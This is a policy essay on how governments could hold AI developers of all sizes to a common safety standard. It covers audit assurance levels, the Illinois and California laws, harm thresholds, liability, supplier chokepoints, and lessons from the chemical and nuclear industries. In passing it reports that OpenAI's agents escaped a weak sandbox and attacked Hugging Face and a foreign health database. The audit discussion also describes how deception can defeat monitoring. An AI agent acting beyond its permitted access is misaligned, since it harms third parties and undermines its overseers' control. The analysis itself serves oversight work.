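An agreement between two governments could reach developers that neither can control alone. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the countries would develop a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which would include criminals and terrorists.

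Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups for keeping disputes from escalating.

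Neither announcement places any duty on a developer. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. California alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked a foreign government's health database. If agents did this to a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack.

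The American government could give that explanation only if it knew what had happened. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim, and no federal equivalent of SB 53 requires American developers to report such incidents to the government. The channel will therefore work only as well as each country's rules for finding out what its developers' models have done.

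## What could hold a dispersed field to a common standard?

No single proposal reaches all five kinds of developer. Independent audits and common risk thresholds suit the few companies that build frontier models, and the threat of a lawsuit works best against developers with money to lose. Cloud companies, hosting sites, payment firms and other suppliers can reach much smaller developers, but they may block lawful work or drive people to less careful suppliers. Companies in two older industries, chemicals and nuclear power, tried to hold one another to a standard. The nuclear operators did much better, partly because inspectors visited every plant and a regulator could shut a plant down.

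### What an auditor can find

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can't judge a company's safety from published documents alone, because many details have to stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors examine this information and publish their conclusions. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), indicating how much confidence it justifies.

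| Level | What auditors do | What they can find | What they would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks, largely trusting what the company tells them | Obvious dangerous abilities, basic failures in safeguards | Well-hidden abilities, intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Gather direct evidence for months and confirm that the model they tested is the one in use | Negligence, selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
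| AAL-3 | Monitor all the company's activities for years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Add surprise inspections, several independent teams and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

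Auditors can already work at the first level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level for all frontier AI, and recommend that the most advanced companies move to the second soon. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from compulsory audits, although the paper openly describes what the cheaper audits would miss.

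An AAL-1 audit of one of OpenAI's products would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the weak sandbox was part of OpenAI's internal research network. An AAL-2 audit covers more of a company but still examines only a sample of its systems. An audit's conclusions also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its models, so Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

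Cost limits audits to fairly large developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 2% for one that takes in $50 million. Even at the lowest AAL-1 price, auditing the 180 or more new Qwen derivatives that appear each day would cost at least $54 million a day, although hardly any of them need an audit.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 under an Act that its General Assembly passed. Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents that the Act makes the developer publish, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

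The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, since they exempted any full copy the state holds from public-records requests. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

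The main weakness is that the auditor checks a company against the framework that the company wrote itself. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise that a company "may" ask outside experts for advice. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that under California's law a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Illinois's Act also sets no minimum for any of the ten topics that a framework must cover, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied with a nearly empty framework.

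Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, but three technology trade groups opposed its audits as premature because there were no certified auditors and no agreed methods or standards. NYU Stern replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will create demand for auditors. This answers the objection about auditors better than the one about standards, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier AI.

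California has begun to fill that gap. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a register of evaluators, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* described a plan for a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write the standards, which would be voluntary.

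### California's ASSURE Act

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids paying auditors for a good result, but it still lets the developer choose the auditor, so a developer can pick one known for mild reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a public-interest body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

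California's proposed ASSURE Act, or AB 1, would take the choice away from the company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the state would assign evaluators to work inside each large frontier developer. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and the definition of such an incident would expand to include losses of control like those of summer 2026.

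The bill, introduced on 7 December 2026, would also cover more companies. It defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue of $500 million. A start-up that spent more than $100 million on a single training run would count as large even with no customers. The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It would cover the model in the earlier example, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is not covered by SB 53. It would still not reach universities, hobbyists or most companies that modify other developers' models.

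A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report monthly how they divide their computing power among research, reducing risk and serving customers, and to have an independent party verify the figures (Newsweek). Checking such figures reliably is one of the hard parts of an AAL-3 audit, so California may enact this requirement before anyone can fully meet it.

### A common floor for dangerous abilities

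Auditors could do more if they had a shared standard to apply. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all frontier companies and one procedure for measuring whether a model has crossed it. Each company could set a stricter threshold. Companies' current thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the company expects, so the same model could cross one and not the other.

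For cyberattacks, the researchers estimate harm separately for each type of attack:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

A model can be much more dangerous than its modest improvement on any single step of an attack suggests. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at an attack with three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 30% of the time. Then 6% of attempts succeed, and if each success causes $100,000 in harm, the total is $60 million a year. A model that raises each step's success rate by ten percentage points doubles the overall success rate to 12% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), which adds another $60 million in harm a year.

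The next step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through an API has a multiplier of 1, restricted access has a lower one, and open weights can have a higher one because people can remove the safeguards. If the multiplier were 3 for open weights and 0.2 for restricted access, the model in the example would add $180 million as an open release and $12 million as a restricted one. A common floor could then allow a company to offer a model to selected customers but forbid it to publish the weights.

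The data behind this proposal are weak. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a floor at 1% of existing harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative too. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

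A different method, for models that automate AI research, measures the usual rate of AI progress and checks whether a new model breaks the trend. This is easier to measure, but the acceleration may be well under way before it shows in the results.

A minimum standard defined by harm could in principle cover a small biology model as well as a huge general one. But a laboratory with five researchers can't estimate worldwide attack rates, so somebody else would have to test its models. Enforcement would also need an oversight body that can inspect and penalise companies, and no such body covers all the frontier companies.

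### Why liability deters some developers and not others

Courts can hold companies, universities and hobbyists liable for harm without first deciding whether they are frontier developers. But developers can't pay more than they own, and small ones reach that limit much sooner.

Suppose a precaution costs c a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁. The accident would cause harm H, and the developer owns assets A. If courts always make the developer pay as much as it can, a developer that cares only about money will take the precaution when

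c ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × the smaller of A and H

Suppose the precaution costs $1 million and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It is clearly worthwhile for society, because it prevents $10 million of expected harm a year.

| Developer | Assets | Expected yearly saving | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $20 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Start-up | $20 million | $200,000 | No |
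| Individual | $20,000 | $200 | No |

A developer would need at least $100 million in assets to find the precaution worthwhile. Lawyers and economists call a party that owns too little to pay a judgment "judgment-proof". Raising the damages would not change the start-up's decision, because the company already stands to lose everything.

Open weights also make liability harder to prove. If someone removes a model's safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never identify the attacker. It could sue the original developer, but would have to persuade a court that the developer should have foreseen the attack and could reasonably have prevented it.

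### When insurers make developers safer

A legislature could require insurance before a developer releases a risky model. In the same example, an insurer that covered the whole $1 billion would charge at least $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. The start-up would now save $10 million by spending $1 million. If it still couldn't afford the lower premium, it could not release the model. That is the right outcome if the insurer has judged the risk correctly, but an overcautious insurer would close a useful business needlessly.

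Insurers improve safety when they can check precautions cheaply and have seen enough accidents to know which precautions work. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. It could refuse to insure dangerous ones, and it learned more about the causes of explosions from each one that happened.

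AI insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and one flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Insurers may therefore exclude AI from their policies or cover only small losses. An insurer that can't tell careful developers from careless ones will charge both the same, and the careless ones then have even less reason to change, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

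Audits could give insurers some of the missing information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and that public buyers require frontier companies to have explicit coverage for those risks. This would add commercial pressure on companies that want government contracts, but it would not affect someone who modifies a model anonymously.

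### Chips and cloud computing

Governments can reach some developers through a chokepoint, a supplier or intermediary that many of them depend on. Computing power is an obvious chokepoint because a few companies make and own most of the chips. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days, which a cloud company would notice. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

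Modifying a model is much harder to notice. Fine-tuning the earlier example model, with 32 billion active parameters, on 10 million tokens takes about 80 minutes of one chip's computing time, although the developer would need several chips to hold all the weights. A rule requiring cloud companies to investigate every job this size would cover a vast amount of ordinary business. A developer could also hide a larger run by distributing it among many suppliers.

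### Hosting sites, app stores and payment firms

Most developers who share or sell models rely on other companies to do so. A hosting site can remove a model, an app store can reject an app, and a payment firm can stop a service from charging its users. These companies can act without knowing how much compute a developer used, and they can reach people whom a regulator can't identify. The earlier evidence on nudify services supports enforcing standards through these companies. Apple and Google eventually removed many of the apps, and MrDeepFakes closed after a provider stopped serving it.

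A supplier can influence a whole community of small developers. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, lost its card payment processor, which objected to AI-generated adult content. The same month, Civitai banned models that reproduce real people. But by July volunteers had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

The copied models show how easily material moves from one supplier to another. Displacement matters less with casual users, many of whom will give up if they can't find an app in a familiar store, than with attackers, who need only one working copy.

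Private companies can also restrict lawful speech and research without the safeguards a court provides. In July 2025, the online game shop itch.io hid its adult games from search after payment companies, under pressure from a campaign group, raised concerns about some of them. Many of the games were legal, but their makers had no judge to appeal to.

A hosting site could treat AI models in the same way, for example by removing every model with altered safeguards, including those that writers and safety researchers use. Governments could reduce this risk by defining what suppliers must remove, requiring them to explain their decisions and giving developers a quick appeal. This would take more staff and slow the removal of clearly illegal material.

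### DNA suppliers

In biology, someone who uses AI to design a virus or toxin usually still has to order DNA, and that order is a chokepoint. Suppliers can compare it with sequences from known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the design came from a frontier chatbot or a university's small protein model, and it leaves the university free to publish.

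Screening also has gaps. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI can make disguise easier. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues described using it to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Screening software missed many of the redesigned toxins. After its makers updated it, it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

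A determined buyer can look for a DNA supplier that does not screen orders, or use a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Effective rules would therefore have to cover all suppliers and the makers of these machines. Such rules would protect only against biological harm. More generally, though, when a dangerous model is too easy to copy, it may be easier to control the physical materials a criminal would need to cause harm with it.

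### How far each proposal reaches

The table compares the proposals for developers within a government's jurisdiction. The first three proposals may not reach a Chinese or anonymous developer, but that developer may still depend on a foreign supplier.

| Proposal | Closed frontier companies | Open-weight companies | Modifiers and start-ups | Universities and non-profits | Individuals and distributed groups |
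|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Good | Good before release | Too expensive for most | Too expensive for most | Very little |
| Common thresholds | Good | Good before release | Only if others do the testing | Only if others do the testing | Very little |
| Liability and insurance | Good, up to their assets | Harder to prove fault | Weak if they own little | Moderate | Very weak |
| Chips and cloud | Good | Good for large training runs | Weak | Weak | Weak |
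| Hosting sites | Very little | Moderate | Good for shared models | Good for shared models | Good for shared models |
| App stores and payment firms | Moderate | Weak | Good for consumer products | Very little | Weak |
| DNA suppliers | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only | Biology only |

Hosting sites are most useful where audits and thresholds are weakest. But none of the proposals does much about an individual who privately modifies a downloaded model to plan a cyberattack, since that person may not need a cloud company, customers or special materials.

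### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association responded later that decade by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport.

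Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, adjusting for the size and type of their plants. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join.

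King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of explicit penalties. In those years members reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check, and a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much. The finding doesn't prove that the programme slowed any company's progress, because companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the records didn't show.

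Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it had reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. AI companies may similarly keep promises to secure their model weights against theft more reliably than promises to prevent their models from harming other people.

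### How nuclear operators inspected one another

The American nuclear industry faced a similar crisis in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the plant.

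Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why the companies took the grades seriously. Another serious accident anywhere could have led the government to close every reactor, so each company had a strong interest in how the others behaved. The institute told chief executives how their plants compared with the rest. The industry's mutual insurer also used the grades in setting premiums.

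The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed up the institute with its power to shut down plants. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's managers, and the chief executive and president soon left.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how reliably a reactor runs, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The government tightened its own rules during the same period, so the institute can't take all the credit. The institute's inspections also missed a problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The government regulator had missed it too.

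### Which of these conditions AI shares

| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI companies | Other AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Every plant | Beginning | Rare |
| Penalty for a poor result | None in the programme | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and the regulator | Limited | Almost none |
| One company's disaster threatens all | Partly | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
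| Everyone takes part | No | Yes | No | No |
| Members compete for customers | Yes | Hardly | Intensely | Often |

Frontier AI companies are moving from the chemical model towards the nuclear one. The White House accord requires its six signatories to hire auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, each company has reason to fear that another's accident will bring harsh rules. Mutual inspection is also practical because there are only a handful of these companies.

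Competition is the biggest difference between the AI and nuclear industries. In the 1980s American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without helping a rival take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn secrets worth billions. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill raised a similar problem in 2011, when it considered the nuclear institute as a model for offshore drilling. AI companies would therefore need independent inspectors instead of one another's staff, or strict limits on what inspectors could take back to their own companies.

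Almost none of the conditions in the nuclear industry apply to the wider field of AI developers. A hobbyist does not lose a licence when another hobbyist causes harm, and no regulator can inspect every home computer. Mutual inspection could work for the companies that train the most powerful models, but enforcing rules for everyone else would have to rely more on suppliers and ordinary law.

### Capture by the largest companies

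Large companies can shape these systems in their favour. They can afford audits that smaller rivals can't, and they have the most staff to help write standards. Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the White House accord. An inspection body that depends on the industry for money and expertise may also protect its members, and the nuclear institute keeps its detailed reports from the public.

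Mowshowitz rejects the claim that California's two new bills would favour the frontier companies, because the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to those companies. This is a good answer to the fear that the bills would crush small competitors, but the frontier companies could still influence the people who inspect them.

Few people have the skills for this work, and they move between companies, research groups and governments. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report with Ziosi, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year may hesitate to criticise it. These three moves do not show that anyone gave biased advice, and a regulator benefits from hiring experts.

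Waiting periods would reduce this conflict, although long ones would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Johnson reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators. Public funding could train more evaluators and pay them independently of the companies they inspect.
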